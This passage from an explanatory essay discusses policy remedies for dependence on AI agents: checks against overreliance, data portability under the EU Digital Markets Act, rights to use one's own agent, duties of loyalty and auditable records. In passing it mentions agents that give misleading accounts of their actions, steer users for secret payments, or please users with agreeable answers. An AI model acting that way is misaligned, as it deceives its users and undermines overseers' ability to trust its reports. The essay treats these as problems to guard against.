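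Other measures are up to the employer. Staff could alternate between checking the agent's work and doing that work themselves. Nobody should approve an order they stand to gain from, and the employer should end any bonus for approving many orders. The employer could also look for signs that checking has lapsed, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Reviewers who miss an error planted as a test could take a break or be retrained.

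Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews. A buyer who knows that short reviews look bad can also leave the page open without reading it. Designs that make people think first have reduced overreliance in experiments, but the paper reports no trial of the whole package with AI agents.

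The time required for regular work without AI is easier to estimate. If the firm's buyers place 50 of the 1,000 quarterly orders by hand, and each takes 40 minutes instead of the 5 they would spend reviewing the agent's version, they work about 29 more hours a quarter, or roughly 3 percent of two full-time buyers' hours. This practice probably helps a new buyer more than an experienced one, since the evidence that AI stops people from learning is stronger than the evidence that experts forget.

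Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with people who expect better explanations and logs to make these measures unnecessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that users rarely read them closely, and that no interface can cure exhaustion. Others expect AI to become so well aligned with people's wishes that it needs no overseer. The paper argues that training on users' approval won't achieve this, because users approve fluent and agreeable answers. This argument doesn't cover other training methods, which might produce a system that needs much less checking. Even then, the firm would still want someone who could buy timber if the provider doubled its price.

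A firm can also limit the AI's influence directly, for instance by letting the agent choose suppliers for at most 60 percent of orders. Oberman proved that a cap on reliance limits what a hostile adviser can take, but the 60 percent cap works only if buyers don't consult the agent about the other 40 percent. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Users can clear the assistant's memory, but then they have to explain everything again. The piano tuner could avoid most of this repetition by keeping her client notes in her own file and letting the assistant read it.

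### Making it possible to leave

Mobile phone numbers are the best-known precedent for portability. From November 2003, American regulators required mobile companies to let departing customers keep their numbers. In *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011), Minjung Park found that prices then fell by about 1 percent on plans with the fewest minutes and by nearly 7 percent on those with the most. Customers who never switched could benefit too, because their company had to work harder to keep them.

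An assistant's memory is harder to move than a phone number. A phone number works the same way on every network, but much of the value of an assistant's memory lies in what the assistant has inferred over years of use. The tuner can export "the school pays late", but the export may not include how the old assistant had learned to handle the late payments.

The European Union has tried portability on a much larger scale. Its Digital Markets Act covers 23 services run by seven very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Since March 2024, most gatekeepers have had to let users move their data. Apple, Google and Microsoft have also had to make default apps easy to change, and some gatekeepers have had to connect their services to competitors'.

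| What the Act requires | What had happened by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let users move their data | More than 40 companies had connected to the new tools, and thousands of people had used them |
| Offer a choice of browser | Aloha, a small browser, reported a 250 percent surge in new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France |
| Connect WhatsApp to other messaging services that ask | Two new services, BirdyChat and Haiket, had connected |
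| Give outside developers access to operating systems | Apple had released solutions for 22 requests and Google for none, although Google had received more than 50 |

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the Digital Markets Act has made digital markets fairer and easier to enter. The Commission enforces the Act, so it was judging its own work. Thousands of people are a tiny share of the EU's roughly 450 million, and a small browser can grow by 250 percent without taking many users from Chrome. These figures don't show that prices fell or that many people left a gatekeeper. Enforcement has also been slow. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into suspected breaches and fined Apple and Meta, while four cases were still open.

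The Act costs gatekeepers money and somewhat inconveniences users, who have to click through choice screens. The European Commission says that some of this friction is temporary, but that gatekeepers can also discourage people from trying alternatives by making their compliance measures needlessly cumbersome.

None of the 23 services was a standalone AI assistant. Several companies and groups asked the Commission to extend the Act to AI, and some wanted it to cover chat histories. The Commission decided not to revise the law for now, though it may use its existing powers to cover some AI services as "virtual assistants". Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reads this as a decision to enforce the existing rules before widening them.

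Those rules already affect AI through the gatekeepers' other products. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two binding decisions. Under the first, from July 2027, people with Android phones, about 60 percent of EU users, can wake a rival assistant by voice and have it do things in their apps, such as book a taxi. Under the second, from January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search.

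*EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that the Android decision covers 11 features, including the long press on the home button and access to Google's on-device AI models. Users can give or refuse consent for each feature. Google objects that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses safety guardrails and risks a security catastrophe, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). The Commission says its measures include robust safeguards, but nobody can check either prediction until the changes arrive.

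The decision will make it easier to replace Gemini, Google's assistant, with ChatGPT, but not to move ChatGPT's memory to a third assistant two years later.

### A right to use one's own agent

Portable data is of little use if large websites block the new agent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose three principles for deciding when they may:

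- Delegation means that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised.
- Transparency means that websites should disclose which agents they block and why, while agents should identify themselves and the people they act for.
- Proportional restriction means that a website should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and by the least restrictive means that works.

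One proposal is to treat an agent like a browser. A shop shouldn't turn a customer away for using Firefox, so it shouldn't turn her away for using an agent that does only what she could do herself. Where she could browse anonymously, the agent could show that someone had authorised it without revealing who.

The third principle still lets websites restrict agents in some cases. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. A shop with struggling servers could limit how many pages each agent loads per minute, but it couldn't ban all agents if that limit relieved the servers enough. Preventing fraud and reserving a support group for humans would also be good reasons for restrictions. A shop couldn't restrict agents to protect its own assistant from competition, and lost advertising revenue might not justify restrictions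 either, since people may already use ad blockers.

Pattison and colleagues suggest that a platform can have good reason to stop a customer from lending her account to a friend, because the friend may get something he would otherwise pay for. They say an AI agent gains no such private benefit. But the company behind the agent might, by taking commissions from shops, and this weakens the comparison between an agent and a browser. They would forbid an agent from collecting training data while it shops, but they don't settle whether it may earn a commission.

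In the United States, they see two possible legal routes. The FTC could treat secret blocking as deception if a platform lets customers believe they have full access. Congress could also pass legislation, and Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026. They expect less from ordinary competition law, because the Supreme Court has affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors.

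*Delegation Rights* makes the best case for letting platforms exclude some agents. Platforms spend money on fraud detection, secure payments and servers, and an agent's maker doesn't bear all the costs when its agent causes trouble. But if platforms can exclude any agent, they can wait until an agent's maker has paid to adapt it to their site, then demand a share of the proceeds.

Suppose an agent's maker would spend $100,000 adapting it to one shop and then earn $150,000 in fees, which equal the full benefit to users. The agent would also cause $60,000 in fraud, which the shop would have to cover. Security work costing $20,000 would cut the fraud to $5,000. (The figures are invented.)

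| Who decides on access | What the agent's maker does | Maker's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop, which would demand half the fees | Doesn't build the agent | $0 | $0 |
| The user | Builds it without the security work | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| The user, if the agent passes a security test | Builds it with the security work | $30,000 | $25,000 |

The paper calls the last arrangement certified delegation. An agent gets protected access if it can show, for example, that the user authorised it and can revoke that permission, that it keeps records for auditors, and that it collects no more data than it needs. The platform can still refuse an agent that doesn't meet the conditions. The paper's simulations are also illustrations, and the paper doesn't recommend one arrangement for every case. Platforms have a better claim to control where other people's privacy is at stake, as on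 a social network where an agent could read messages from its user's friends.

Who writes the certification test matters a great deal. If the largest platforms wrote it, users could be unable to challenge its standards, as is the case with the Coalition for Better Ads.

### Making agents loyal

An agent that can access every shop may still put its maker's interests ahead of its user's. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) urges developers to build agent advocates, which users control and which serve only their users' interests. An advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that the user could see and control what it did with their data.

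They set three conditions. The public needs access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own, since a small company that builds on a competitor's model can be harmed if the competitor changes strategy. Agents need open standards for safety and for working together, so that users don't all have to join one company's network. Regulators need to stop platforms from shutting advocates out, perhaps by forbidding platforms to block agents from their websites.

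Kapoor and colleagues predicted that without such measures, the first successful agents would be platform agents. So far they have been right, since the best-known consumer agents all come from large technology companies or from AI companies with similar ambitions. The case for their remedy is weaker. They admit that earlier attempts to decentralise digital technology often failed, that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, and that a company could start with a loyal agent and later change its mind. No one yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system is loyal, whoever owns it.

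Advocates could also differ in quality. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that weaker agents do predictably worse when they negotiate with stronger ones. A tenant with a free AI agent might therefore lose to a landlord with an expensive one, even if both agents were perfectly loyal.

A legal duty could make platform agents more loyal without replacing them. Under long-established law, human agents such as estate agents already owe the people they represent duties of loyalty, care and obedience, and financial advisers have similar duties to their clients. If Meta owed such a duty, it couldn't have Muse choose the tuner's $170 dehumidifier over a $140 one in return for a secret payment from the shop. The duty of care would require Muse to make a reasonable search, but not to visit all forty shops.

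The robo-advisor cases suggest that such a duty could get users compensated, but slowly. Schwab's customers received their compensation years late. The duty could also cost users money, because most of what Muse does is free, and a company that can't earn money by steering its users may start charging them.

Loyalty doesn't preserve skill, either. The tuner could forget how to run her bookings while a perfectly loyal assistant ran them for her.

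### Giving affected people a say

A choir whose invitations end up in other people's spam folders cannot switch those people to a different filter, and it has no adviser to sue. People in its position need a way to change the rules. The history of earlier tools suggests that this requires publicly observable facts, independent infrastructure and a formal way to object.

Standards bodies could reserve voting seats for users, small shops and publishers, which the foundation behind MCP doesn't do. They would also have to pay for technical help, or a lone volunteer would be arguing with many full-time engineers. But a seat may matter less than good evidence. AdGuard had its own data on filter lists, which helped it win concessions from Google without a vote.

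Better records would give users similar evidence about agents. A useful record would list which shops an agent considered, why it rejected some of them, and who paid whom. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, so companies or auditors would need to compare the record with the raw log of the agent's actions. The record would also reveal a lot about the user, which is a good reason to keep it on her own device.

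Kapoor and colleagues propose handling disputes through digital clearinghouses, independent servers that agents' transactions would pass through. A clearinghouse would look for fraud and collusion and offer a remedy when an agent misbehaved. Credentials would link each agent to a person or company that could be held responsible. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become the new platforms, because each would do only one job. That limit may not be enough, since card networks also do mostly one job and shops still complain about their fees.

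Agents could make it easier to complain collectively. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could find people with the same grievance and coordinate a response. For example, the choir's agent might find 300 other small senders with the same problem.

Powerful companies can also use processes for challenging decisions. The Commission published draft measures for Android in April 2026 and invited comments before making its decision in July. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, the final version gave some control back to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

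### What restraint costs

A firm that limits how much it delegates may lose business to competitors that delegate more. It can still afford some measures, such as placing 50 orders a quarter by hand. But keeping a second buyer as a precaution costs a whole salary, and a competitor that dismissed both its buyers could undercut the firm for years before anything went wrong. The forty restaurants would need a rule that bound all of them, or an agreement to bargain with the booking service together, because restraint by one owner would not help them.

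Rules of this kind are hard to keep when competitors abroad don't have them. In his list of research projects, Raymond Douglas calls red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term. He adds that this approach depends on finding barriers that are clear, useful and feasible. A rule that lasts five years could still be worth having if people used the time to agree on open standards or train staff, but otherwise it would only postpone the problem.

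Friction can also deny people benefits. A doctor who does 500 colonoscopies a year might do every tenth one without AI to stay in practice. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as in earlier trials, about four patients a year will leave with growths that the AI would have helped to find. Practising on recorded procedures would avoid that harm, provided it preserved the skill just as well. Someone who can't use a keyboard may depend on an agent to shop at all, so forcing them to go a week without it would be cruel.

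These drawbacks are a reason to use friction selectively. In Anthropic's records, fewer than 1 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so a product could require careful approval for those and let most others proceed without it.

Rules can also protect the companies they were meant to restrain. A $50,000 security test would barely affect Meta but could put a two-person company with a more loyal agent out of business. The Digital Markets Act avoids this by imposing its duties only on gatekeepers. A certification scheme can't exempt small companies so easily, because a badly secured agent is dangerous no matter who makes it. It could set lighter tests for agents that can't spend money, or use public funds to pay for small companies' tests.

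### What has to come before dependence

| Remedy | If it comes early | If it comes after people depend on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring work without AI | Gives a baseline | Nobody knows how well people used to do |
| Regular work without AI | Takes a few hours a quarter | Becomes retraining, and the people who could teach it may have left |
| Exportable memory | Needs a clause in the first contract | The provider has little reason to agree |
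| Open standards for agents | Few services have to change | Shops may have built their systems around one company's agent |
| Right to use another agent | Keeps several suppliers in business | Still helps anyone who can move their data |
| Duty of loyalty | Discourages steering | Still allows compensation |

The first four remedies lose much of their value if they come late. Regulators can impose portability on an established company, as the EU did, but doing so took a new law and years of dispute over details that a customer could have settled in her first contract. Skills are even harder to recover, because a court can order a company to hand over the tuner's client list but can't replace the training her apprentice never got.

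Late remedies also face more opposition, if Jedlička is right about "AI-loyalists". Forty restaurants that haven't yet joined a booking service can insist on keeping their own customer lists. Once they get most of their bookings through it, they may fear that making the same demand will disrupt next Saturday's dinner service.

Most people haven't yet handed their shopping to an agent, so they can still use the early remedies there while they are easier to apply. Delegation has gone further in programming, where one OpenAI team has stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions.
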